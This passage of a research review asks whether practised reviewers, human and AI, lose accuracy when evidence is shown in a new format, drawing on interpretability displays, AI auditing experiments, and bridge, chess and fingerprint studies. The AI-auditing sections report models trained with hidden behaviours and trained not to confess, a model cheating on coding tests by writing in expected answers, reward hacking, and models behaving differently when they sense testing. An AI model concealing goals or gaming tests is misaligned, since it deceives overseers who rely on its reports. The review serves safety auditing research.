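*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the best single method's score of 49%. Entrants supplied ten images or captions for each trojan, and new participants answered the same kind of question. An improved version of one of the best 2023 methods set a new record. Another entry listed words, instead of showing pictures, for concepts that affected the faulty network more than a clean one. Across the two rounds, at least one method worked for every pasted-picture and object trojan, but none worked for the style trojans.

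The entrants also had to find four secret trojans themselves, using any method they liked. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries found all four, two found three, and one, which used SNAFUE from Casper's earlier work, found only the spoon. The other four entrants used their own methods.

Twenty guesses can't show whether people read their own displays best, because the methods differed as well as the people. One of the wrong guesses also seems to have been caused by the display. The network labeled images as punching bags when they contained a potted plant, and the SNAFUE entrant guessed boxing gloves. The method had probably found something the network normally associates with punching bags, a weakness that Casper's team had already described in 2023.

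### Feature displays for language models

More recent displays mostly deal with language models. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate signals called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a page that a reviewer might see for one feature of a news classifier. The page has snippets of text that activate the feature, all about sports statistics, a box where users can try their own text, and charts that relate the feature to the model's predictions and mistakes.

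People can interpret such features moderately well. In a test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a person sees several pieces of text, all but one of which activate the same feature, and has to pick the odd one out. Average accuracy over 56 features was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it rose to 78% when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but still better than chance.

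The choice of examples therefore matters a lot, even when the layout stays the same. A reviewer who has practised only on the strongest examples may misjudge how clear a feature is. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) similarly criticises studies that ask people whether a description fits a neuron's strongest examples. Such a test can't show whether the description also fits weaker examples, or whether everything that matches the description activates the neuron.

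In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a written explanation of a feature and chose which of two similar texts would activate it. With the best method for writing explanations, they averaged 43.67 out of 50 (87%), where guessing would give 25. Comparing this with the 65% above doesn't show that written explanations work better than examples, because choosing between two texts is an easier task and the features were different.

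*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports the study that comes closest to moving people between displays. Eighteen computer science undergraduates each used three displays in about an hour: a heat map of the input words that influenced the output, a three-dimensional plot that placed a prompt near similar instructions, and a graph that traced features through the model's layers. Each display came with an explanation written by an AI model.

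The students found the heat map hardest to use, giving it a median rating of 3 out of 5, while the three-dimensional plot got a 5 for clarity. But they answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly. Novices got 95% right, and the students with the most experience of language models got 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score, and suggest that the tool lowered the barriers for beginners.

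Experience may have helped, but the questions were too easy to show it. The average novice missed only about half a question out of nine, which left little room for scores to vary. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. Eidt and Feldhus recorded experience with language models in general, so a high score from an experienced student doesn't show whether practice with a particular display helps.

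The format of an explanation doesn't always matter. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) randomly assigned people to explanations in pictures, rules or ordinary language, for a task in which a program searches for good settings. Having an explanation made a difference, but which format people got made no measurable difference. Each participant worked without an explanation and then with one of the three formats, so nobody had to switch between formats.

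There is still little research on how people read the internals of language models. According to *PatchLens* (2026), almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other methods, such as heat maps. One finding is that people systematically misread heat maps because they assume a highlighted region caused the output, even when the model didn't rely on it. The readers of reasoning text who chose the sentence mentioning 60 metres made a similar mistake by taking something relevant for a cause.

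Showing two kinds of evidence about the same feature is a partial remedy. Participants in the user study for *ConceptViz* (2025) valued being able to check a feature's written explanation against the text that activated it, since the two sometimes disagreed. This supports using richer displays, though the evidence is only what participants said they liked.

### A better display and a familiar one

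These results show that some displays are better than others for people who have never used them. All 1,000 of Casper's participants are like the untrained third group that a crossed design can include. Their scores help to estimate how hard each display is, but not how much unfamiliarity with a display lowers performance.

Suppose a reviewer who has read display X every day for a year finds 70% of new trojans with it, while beginners find 30% (both figures are invented). The reviewer's employer then switches to display Y, with which beginners find 49%. The reviewer might drop to 49%, stay at 70%, or do better, and we can't tell which from the beginners' scores.

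Whether a reviewer's skill with display X carried over to display Y would depend on what they had learned. They might have noticed that these images often include things the network properly associates with the wrong answer, such as boxing gloves when the wrong answer is a punching bag, and learned to ignore them. That should help with display Y too. If they had mainly learned which smudges in display X usually turn out to be forks, they would have to start again.

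Familiarity may have affected even the beginners. SNAFUE shows fragments of real images, and everyone is used to looking at photographs, which may partly explain why it did well. But the worst displays were close to noise, and it's hard to believe any amount of practice would have helped much if the trigger wasn't visible.

Switching between two visualisation methods isn't strictly a format shift, because the methods recover different information about the network. For example, one method's ten images may show something like the prongs of a fork while another's don't. A crossed design could handle this, because any information missing from a display would be missing for both groups and would count as part of that display's difficulty.

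Researchers could build such an experiment from Casper's materials, using two visualisation methods as the formats and giving feedback after each training question. They would need more than twelve trojans to keep every case new. A purer test would use a single method and change only the presentation, for example by showing the same features and strengths in a table and in a bar chart. None of the studies above did either.

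### AI reviewers with different tools

Human auditors are scarce, and once they know what was wrong with a model, they can't fairly audit it again. Researchers can start an AI auditor afresh for each attempt, so it can audit the same model many times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used AI auditors to compare tools on a scale that would be impractical with people.

The researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and praising everything Anthropic's researchers do while treating other people normally. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that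 described it.

The AI reviewer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call an investigator agent, was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the model under investigation in all thirteen set-ups, and in twelve of them it also had an extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 attempts per set-up.

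Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model has to continue from them. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

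Five other tools use the model's internals. They include activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and lists of sparse autoencoder features. Two more are steering tools, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty. The last of the twelve gives the agent 50 summaries from Petri, a program in which one model invents test scenarios for another.

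| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. With document-trained models and the weaker of the two kinds of secrecy training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. A ranking of displays that holds for one set of cases may therefore not hold for another, and experiments with people would carry the same risk.

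### Why good tools didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In a second test, another model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

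Agents often didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues noted in an earlier write-up that agents would call a tool five to ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation.

This seems similar to how people went back to the original transcript display when they needed to check something. Language models are trained heavily on chat, so chat may be the agent's trained format. But ordinary conversation also worked quite well for many of the behaviours, and that alone could be a good reason for an agent to prefer it.

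The second explanation is that the tools distracted the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. This helped with some behaviours. Out of 64 attempts, agents caught the models that agree with mistaken users 41 times, up from 17, but they caught the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare only 37 times, down from 60. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

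The third is that it's easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The list of features included a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents attributed this to flattery.

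A tool could also greatly increase how often agents succeeded. In one group of attempts, agents noticed a model's hidden hostility to AI regulation once in 16 tries. They noticed it 8 times with the sparse autoencoder features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and 14 times with activation oracles.

The gap is real, but some of it may come from the amount of material the agent received. For sparse autoencoders, the test without an agent used features from a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received features from 50 prompts. Similarly, the assisted tools raised success from about 35% to over 50% by running many more prompts than the unassisted tools, so the improvement isn't evidence that agents read one layout better than another.

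Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think stronger agents may need less assistance. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave much stronger models three interpretability tools and found that none helped.

The AI reviewers had to predict how a model would react to a change in its prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the function's output range as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`. The reviewer saw the original conversation and could call a tool up to five times before estimating whether renaming the inputs would change the answer.

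Claude Opus 4.8 did no better with sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles or written descriptions of the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The same was true of models from OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but the changes made no difference.

The tools changed the AI reviewer's answers, but the improvements and the new mistakes cancelled out. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The written descriptions included such a statement for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. The reviewer had to guess at causes from things that appeared together, much as people do with heat maps. Rearranging the display wouldn't fix that, and more practice with it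 might not either.

### Giving an automated auditor extra material

An AI auditor can also be affected by what it reads before it starts. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* with Petri, which uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The target is the model being tested. The auditor invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the output of any software the target tries to run. The judge then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the target showed a certain behaviour, usually from 1 to 10.

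Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the situations more realistic, since a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

Slater and colleagues studied coding agents and gave the auditor either nothing extra, a real codebase to use for inspiration, or transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. They used two auditors and two targets, with 20 audits for nearly every combination, and averaged the scores of three judges. The clearest results were for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible coding task. These are the average scores:

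| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The codebase clearly lowered the score in the two pairs where Grok was the auditor. In the other two, the score was already so close to the minimum of 1 that it could hardly fall. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairs. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on scores for the other two behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wants a bad change to the code.

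The auditor had received transcripts of the target's past behaviour, along with the abstract of the benchmark paper to explain where they came from. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the rise in scores remained. A short description of a test that tempts models to cheat was apparently enough to help the auditor design one, and the transcripts, which could have revealed the target's weaknesses, added only a little.

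The rise also disappeared when they used another team's instructions for testing reward hacking. The fall was more robust, as a library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs in that second scenario.

Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase may limit the auditor's imagination, or that a more realistic situation may make the target behave better. The second idea has some support, since the judges' realism ratings rose noticeably only in the two pairs where reward hacking fell. But Grok was the auditor in both, and it may have written different kinds of test once it had the codebase.

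These experiments changed the information auditors received as well as its format. An auditor with a codebase or an abstract knows things that an auditor without them doesn't, so the results can't be evidence that unfamiliar formats hurt performance. The results also don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how often these targets cheat in ordinary use. An average of 9.1 isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 4.8.

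Slater and colleagues say that they presented the transcripts very simply and that other presentations might work better. The auditor saw shortened messages and had to request the full text of each one separately. Giving the auditor the same transcripts in two layouts would test whether the format matters.

To test familiarity as well, researchers could use two copies of one model as the two groups in a crossed design. Unlike two people, the copies would be identical before training, so the experiment could be smaller than a human one. It would not show whether people respond to practice in the same way.

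## Bridge and chess experts shown rearranged material

Nobody seems to have published a test of practised AI reviewers in a new layout, so the nearest evidence comes from experts in other fields, such as bridge. Bridge players normally sort their thirteen cards by suit, then by rank within each suit, so an experienced player has seen thousands of hands in that layout. The order of the cards has no effect on the game, so shuffling them changes only how the hand looks, not what it is worth.

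### Sorted and shuffled hands

In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues showed sorted and shuffled hands to Chinese bridge experts and to laypeople who knew playing cards but not bridge. They analysed results from 50 people in each group. All the experts held the rank of National Master or higher and had trained for more than 10,000 hours. The two groups were similar in age, education and scores on a reasoning test.

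Each hand appeared on screen as four columns of cards. In half of the hands every column held a single suit, and in the other half the suits were mixed. Separately, the cards in each column either ran from high to low or were in random order. Everyone saw all four resulting layouts.

In the recognition test, people studied 20 hands for five seconds each, did a minute of subtraction, and then looked at 15 hands and said which ones they had seen. They did this four times. About half of the test hands were old. A third of the others were completely new, and the rest were old hands with one high card changed, so that the king of spades might become the jack of spades or the king of hearts.

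People can trade speed for accuracy, so Liu and colleagues combined the two into one score. They divided a person's average time for correct answers by the proportion of answers that were correct, so lower scores are better. Someone who takes 2,000 milliseconds and gets 80% right scores 2,500, and so does someone who takes 1,600 milliseconds and gets 64% right. The score can therefore hide a difference in accuracy that would matter a lot when hiring a safety reviewer. It also doesn't separate sensitivity from the response threshold.

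When each column held one suit, the experts' score was about 1,400 milliseconds better than the laypeople's. Mixing the suits worsened the experts' score by about 1,200 milliseconds but had no significant effect on the laypeople's, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The published intervals imply that the experts were still about 300 milliseconds ahead. That gap could easily be chance, but a small advantage may have remained.

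Even in their trained format, the experts couldn't reliably spot the near-copies. They rejected about half of them, no better than guessing, although they did better on completely new hands. They seem to have recognised the general look of a hand, and one changed card didn't alter it enough for them to notice. A reviewer who works this way could miss the single line that makes a log dangerous, whatever the layout.

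The recall test used different hands. People saw each one for five seconds and then immediately picked out the cards they remembered. This time the experts beat the laypeople whether or not the suits were mixed. Mixing the suits lowered recall in both groups, but much more among the experts (F(1,98) = 30.21, p < 0.001). The published statistics imply that the experts lost about 23 percentage points and the laypeople about 5, which cut the experts' lead from about 29 points to about 12.

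The laypeople can serve as the untrained group in a crossed design, so their 5-point loss is a rough estimate of how much harder the mixed layout is for anyone. The remaining 18 points of the experts' loss may come from unfamiliarity with the layout, though the true figure may well be lower. Bidding in bridge depends on how many cards a player has in each suit, which is easy to see in a sorted hand, so someone who had played with shuffled hands for ten years might still remember sorted ones better. The experiment included no such players, and they would be hard to recruit.

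Sorting the cards by rank made no significant difference to the scores in either test. For recall, this may be partly because Liu and colleagues told people to remember every card below a ten as an "X". That covered about eight cards in each hand, and putting a column in order can't help much if most of its cards are X's.

The experts' own accounts would have been a poor guide to these results. After the recognition test, 86% of them said that they had memorised the honour cards (the ace, king, queen, jack and ten), and only 12% mentioned suits. The honour cards did matter to them, because when the suits were mixed, these cards made up a larger share of what they recalled than of the hands themselves. But whether the experts beat the laypeople at recognition depended on how the suits were arranged. If reviewers are similar, an employer can't learn which parts of a layout are safe to change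 by asking them which parts they rely on.

### Chunks, templates and abstract knowledge

The usual explanation for results like these is chunking. A chunk is a group of items that someone has seen together so often that they can remember it as one item. The psychologist George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and each chunk can contain many items. Seven unrelated cards would fill a layperson's memory, but an expert who sees the ace, king and queen of spades as one chunk uses only one of the seven places for all three.

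William Chase and Herbert Simon used this idea to explain chess skill. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) summarises their account, in which experts have ordinary memory capacity but larger chunks. Template theory, a later extension by Fernand Gobet and Simon, adds bigger patterns with slots for the details that vary. A bridge player might have a template for a hand with five good spades and need only fill in the other cards.

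Researchers can't observe chunks directly, so they infer them from how people recall things. The traditional timing method counts chess pieces placed in quick succession as one chunk and treats a pause of more than about two seconds as the start of another. Gong and colleagues instead had people recall the same position repeatedly and counted pieces as a chunk if they were recalled together, in any order, on two attempts. For one participant, the new method found a single chunk of six pieces where the timing method found three smaller chunks. By the new method, chess players' chunks for real game positions differed from non-players' in nearly every respect, and stronger players tended to have larger chunks.

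If experts recognise chunks by sight, changing the layout should hurt their performance, because the familiar patterns are gone. A rival account, SEEK theory, attributes expert memory to more abstract knowledge, such as how the pieces work together or what makes a hand strong. That knowledge should still help when the appearance changes, as long as the rules stay the same.

### Hands with new symbols

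In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these accounts by changing the symbols on the cards. They retested the experts about a month after the first experiment and analysed results from 44 of them. In some hands, stars, squares, triangles and circles replaced the four suits. In others, the numbers 1 to 5 replaced the honour cards, with 4 taking the ace's value, 3 the king's, and so on. A third set of hands had both changes.

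New symbols for the suits and for the honour cards both made recognition worse. When both were unfamiliar, sorting the hand by suit no longer gave the experts a significant advantage. Chunking theory would predict this, since the sorted hands still followed the abstract rule of keeping each suit together, and the rule didn't help.

In recall, by contrast, each kind of new symbol lowered accuracy by only two or three percentage points on average, while mixing the suits lowered it by about 24. Sorting by suit still helped when all the suits and honour cards had new symbols. Liu and colleagues conclude that experts use both visual familiarity and abstract knowledge to recall a hand.

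The case for abstract knowledge is weaker than this suggests. The second experiment included no laypeople, who might also find a column of stars easier to remember than a jumble of shapes. Part of the argument also depends on finding no significant difference between old and new honour cards in shuffled hands, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The scores for ordinary cards came from the first experiment, so the experts had already practised the task when they saw the new symbols, and that practice could have hidden some of the loss.

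New symbols also made experts more likely to mistake a near-copy for a hand they had seen. In shuffled hands with the new suits, they correctly rejected a little over 60% of near-copies when the honour cards had their usual names, but only about 39% when numbers replaced the names. Their rejection of completely different hands didn't change significantly, so a test with only obvious cases would have missed the increase in errors.

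If the recall results carried over to reviewers, renaming the labels in a log viewer would do less harm than splitting up items that they are used to seeing together. This is still a guess based on studies of playing cards, but it would be easy to test.

### Random chess positions

Researchers have collected far more data on chess. Chase and Simon found that after a glance at a position from a real game, strong players recalled many more of the pieces than weaker players. When the pieces stood on random squares, this advantage nearly disappeared. For a long time, this was the standard example of how narrow expertise can be.

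Later experiments showed that some of the advantage usually remains. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) collected 45 studies in which people of different skill levels recalled randomised material, such as shuffled chess positions and bridge hands, scrambled musical notes, and computer programs with their lines out of order. The experts did better in 49 of the 55 experiments.

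For the 28 samples with enough data, the overall correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. In a group with equal numbers of experts and novices, this would put the experts' average recall about 0.9 standard deviations above the novices'. Correcting for small studies with weak results that had probably gone unpublished reduced the correlation to 0.29, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Experts had a moderate advantage by either estimate, so Chase and Simon's result now looks more like that of a study too small to detect a modest effect than evidence of no effect.

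Chunking theory can explain why. A random position still contains a few familiar groups of pieces by accident, and experts know more groups to recognise. Computer simulations based on chunking had already predicted a reduced advantage. Sala and Gobet argue that theories based only on high-level knowledge can't explain the result, because a random position has no plan or strategy to understand.

The same argument could also explain the 12-point lead that bridge experts kept on shuffled hands. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to abstract knowledge, but the experts may just have noticed small chunks, such as an ace and king of one suit that happened to be close together. The experiment can't rule this out.

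Programming is probably the part of the meta-analysis most relevant to people who read agent transcripts. Across six samples, the correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled programs was 0.36, so programmers evidently keep some advantage when the usual order is gone. But a scrambled program generally doesn't work, and nobody could tell from a random chess position what the original game looked like. In both cases the researchers destroyed information as well as changing the layout, so these results probably exaggerate the effect of a change in format alone.

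Mirror-image chess positions are a fairer comparison, because the pieces attack and defend each other much as before. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) cites experiments that mirrored the board or moved part of a position across it. Both changes affected recall, which suggests that players remember exact squares as well as the relations between pieces.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a chess player's knowledge is tied to exact squares. Gong and colleagues describe a study by Linhares and Brum in which stronger players were better at grouping positions by abstract similarity. Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players did so because the instructions told them to. Neil Charness, a psychologist who studies chess and bridge, suggested that skilled players have several ways of representing a position and use whichever suits the task. If that is right, an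 expert who relies on visual patterns in a five-second memory test may rely on something else to make a decision.

### Remembering evidence and judging it

Most of the tests so far measured how well people remembered a hand or position after it was taken away. A safety reviewer judges the evidence while it is still in view, and can scroll back to check a line. So a reviewer might remember much less of a transcript in a new layout and still judge it just as well.

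Bridge players rarely have to think about a shuffled hand, because before bidding they sort their cards into the format they trained on. Liu and colleagues gave the experts five seconds and no way to move the cards, which prevented this sorting. Their results may apply more to a reviewer who is skimming than to one who has an afternoon to read.

Liu and colleagues cite a chess study in which experts had no significant advantage on random positions after a brief look but did after a longer one. Sala and Gobet found no significant effect of viewing time across their studies, but they couldn't separate the effect of time from differences between the fields, because chess players typically had seconds and programmers often had minutes.

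Reviewers need memory to compare distant parts of a long transcript. Tasks such as comparing two fingerprints side by side need much less, so the bridge results probably apply better to long transcripts than to a single chart.

### Familiar solutions that block better ones

Bilalić and colleagues did study decisions with the evidence in view, since their chess problems stayed on the screen. But they were interested in inflexible thinking, in particular the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. This can happen even when the layout is familiar.

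In the classic 1942 demonstration, Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which could be solved the same way. On the next two puzzles, more than 80% missed a simpler method. When only the simpler method would work, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that hadn't done the first five puzzles.

The chess version used a position with two ways to force checkmate. Smothered mate, a well-known trick that young players learn, took five moves, and a less familiar mate took three. Bilalić and colleagues asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something quicker. All the grandmasters found the three-move win, as did 50% of the International Masters (the next rank down), 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters.

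The players who missed the three-move win all found it when Bilalić and colleagues showed them the same position with one bishop on a different square, which made the smothered mate impossible. By comparing their results with those of weaker players who saw only this second version, the researchers estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations below them.

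The players who missed the quicker win typically searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who found it. Other experts badly underestimated how hard the problem was. Twelve of them saw both solutions and predicted, on average, that 59% of candidate masters would find the better one. If reviewers are as bad at guessing what their colleagues will overlook, asking a senior reviewer whether others would catch a problem can't replace testing them.

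The effect was smaller on four problems that were more like ordinary play. International Masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The strongest players were again the least affected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise itself makes people rigid.

A third experiment was closer to how reviewers use cues. Twelve players who specialised in a particular line of play first saw a position in which a standard plan works. In the next, one piece had moved, which spoiled the plan. In the last, that piece was still on its new square, but several other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters realised this, and nobody else did. Most of the players considered the right plan and rejected it.

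A reviewer could make the same mistake with a log. Suppose they have learned that an agent is behaving well when it asks for permission before editing a file. They might see the request, relax, and not notice that the agent edited a different file. This can happen even when the format is familiar, so keeping the layout fixed wouldn't prevent it.

### Bridge with changed rules

In a 1989 study, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play a modified version of the game against a computer. Some changes were perceptual, and others altered the game's deeper structure. According to a summary by Bilalić and colleagues, the deep changes gave experts more trouble than novices, while perceptual changes impaired novices more. The experts still played the modified game better than the novices.

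The perceptual changes are the ones relevant to format shifts, and here people were making decisions instead of reciting cards from memory. The result is some evidence against a large drop in performance when the format is unfamiliar, at least for experts who can see their cards and have time to think. But the summary gives no figures, and a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

Bilalić and colleagues object that deep changes to the rules create a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. That seems right about bridge, but people at work sometimes have to follow new rules. *Expertise as mental set* describes a study of accountants who had just read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard deductions. The experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly.

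Reviewers could have similar trouble if an evaluator began counting refusals as failures after previously leaving them out. A table with the same layout would mean something different, and the people who had read the most tables might be the slowest to adjust. If the evaluator introduced a new viewer on the same day, it couldn't tell which change had caused the reviewers' mistakes.

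## Fingerprint examiners shown inverted and separated prints

Turning a fingerprint upside down is a clean format shift because every ridge is still there and turning the picture back undoes the change. Examiners normally turn a print upright first, so nearly all their practice is in comparing upright prints. In casework, they put a print from a crime scene next to a suspect's and decide whether the same finger made both. Unlike the bridge players in the memory tests, they can look at the evidence while they judge it.

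### A predicted loss that didn't appear

Thompson and Tangen (2014), in *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, expected examiners to do worse with inverted prints because people do much worse with inverted faces. Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025), in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, put the usual drop for faces, called the inversion effect, at about 20%. An inverted face contains the same information as an upright one, so a common explanation is that people have seen far more upright faces. If so, inversion should hurt people who have a lot of practice with a kind of image and make no difference to beginners. Busey and Vanderkolk had also found earlier that examiners' brain responses were delayed when they looked at inverted prints.

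Thompson and Tangen tested 13 examiners from Australian police forces, with an average of 13.5 years of experience, and 30 students with none. Each person judged 36 pairs of prints, half of them upright and half inverted, and saw each pair for a minute. A third of the pairs came from the same finger, a third came from different people whose prints a national database search had returned as similar, and the rest were random mismatches. Examiners are nearly perfect on clean prints, so the researchers added speckled noise until three experts thought too little detail remained to make an identification.

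The examiners still got 87.2% right, compared with 71.9% for the students. Averaged across the two groups, accuracy was 79.5% for both upright and inverted prints. The effect of inversion didn't differ significantly between examiners and students (p = .102). Inversion also didn't noticeably change how readily people called a match.

### How much thirteen examiners can rule out

The examiners could still have lost accuracy. Because the averages were identical, if one group lost accuracy, the other must have gained about as much. By a rough calculation, a p-value of .102 implies that each group's accuracy changed by three or four percentage points, but the averages don't show which group got worse. If the examiners did, their true loss could have been as large as ten points.

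A loss as large as the bridge experts' 23-point drop in recall is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a five-point loss, which would raise the examiners' errors from 13 to 18 in every hundred judgements. If inversion affects all examiners equally, an 80% chance of detecting a loss that size would require about forty examiners each judging 18 upright and 18 inverted pairs, as in this experiment, or about ten examiners each judging a hundred of both. Experts are hard to recruit, so giving each of them more pairs is probably the easier way to get a clear answer.

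A small group can reveal an inversion effect, though. *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces* (Chin, Evans and colleagues, 2018) found one with only 11 experienced radiologists, who saw each mammogram for one second and said whether it was normal. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.25 to 0.99 when the mammograms were upside down, while their threshold hardly changed. Ten less experienced radiologists showed no loss.

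The experienced radiologists dropped from about 70% correct to 67%. The fingerprint experiment would almost certainly not have detected a drop that small. Chin and colleagues showed everyone the same 20 mammograms both upright and inverted. This makes the comparison more precise by removing differences in difficulty between images, but it also means that people saw every case twice.

### Comparing and remembering

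Thompson and Tangen's preferred explanation is that their task required little memory. Recognising a face means comparing it with an upright face stored in memory, whereas their participants compared two prints side by side, both upside down. They admitted that this explanation made sense only in hindsight, but they used it to predict that inversion should do little or no harm when people compare two faces side by side.

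Estudillo and Wong (2024), in *The role of inversion and face masks*, ran an experiment that tests this. They asked 130 students whether two photographs showed the same person. Sometimes the faces appeared together, and sometimes the second appeared four seconds after the first had gone. These are the average d′ scores for faces without masks:

| | Upright | Inverted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.37 | 1.60 | 0.77 |
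| Four-second gap | 1.78 | 0.40 | 1.38 |

The prediction was only partly right, because inversion hurt performance much less when the faces were side by side, but the loss was still large. Memory may not explain all of the difference, since the students could look at a side-by-side pair for as long as they liked but saw the first face for only a second and a half when there was a delay between the two.

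Thompson and Tangen also tested how well examiners match prints from memory. In one experiment, 16 examiners and 42 students looked at a print for five seconds while counting aloud, to stop them from describing it to themselves in words. After a five-second blank, a second print appeared. The examiners recognised 54% of the matches and rejected 82% of the similar-looking mismatches. The students recognised 62% of the matches and rejected 46% of the mismatches.

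If "same" is treated as the positive response, these averages give a d′ of about 1.0 for the examiners and 0.2 for the students. The examiners were reluctant to say "same", with a c of about 0.4, while the students leaned slightly the other way. We can't be sure that the gap caused the examiners' caution, because the study had no side-by-side condition for comparison. Other studies have also found that examiners tend to risk missing a match, which could let a guilty person go, rather than risk declaring a false one.

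The same people also took a longer memory test. They studied 50 prints, unscrambled words for five minutes, and then tried to recognise the same fingers from new impressions. Overall accuracy was close to guessing in both groups, at 54.2% for the examiners and 52.4% for the students. But the examiners recognised only 33% of the fingers they had seen and correctly rejected 75% of the new ones, while the students got 52% of each right. The main difference was in their thresholds for calling a finger familiar, so a test that counted only recognised fingers would have made the examiners look worse than the students.

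Corbett, Tangen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* by requiring everyone to choose an answer, so caution couldn't lower anyone's score. The 44 examiners and 44 novices each studied a crime-scene print for 30 seconds and, half a second later, tried to pick the matching finger from ten candidates. The examiners were right 76% of the time and the novices 41%, while guessing would give 10%. Examiners evidently have a good short-term memory for prints, at least when they are free to put what they see into words.

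Time pressure is the only change that clearly reduced examiners' accuracy within a single experiment. Thompson and Tangen showed 20 examiners and 20 students pairs of prints side by side, for either two seconds or a minute. The longer view improved the examiners' accuracy by 19.5 percentage points and the students' by 6.8. Even so, the averages imply that the examiners were more accurate after two seconds (about 77%) than the students were after a minute (about 68%). Most of the examiners had said they disliked the experiment because they thought nobody could match prints accurately that fast.

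The effect of time pressure on the examiners' threshold for declaring a match is less clear. When they saw the prints only briefly, they stayed relatively accurate on pairs that obviously didn't match, which may mean that their threshold rose when they were rushed.

### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar objects

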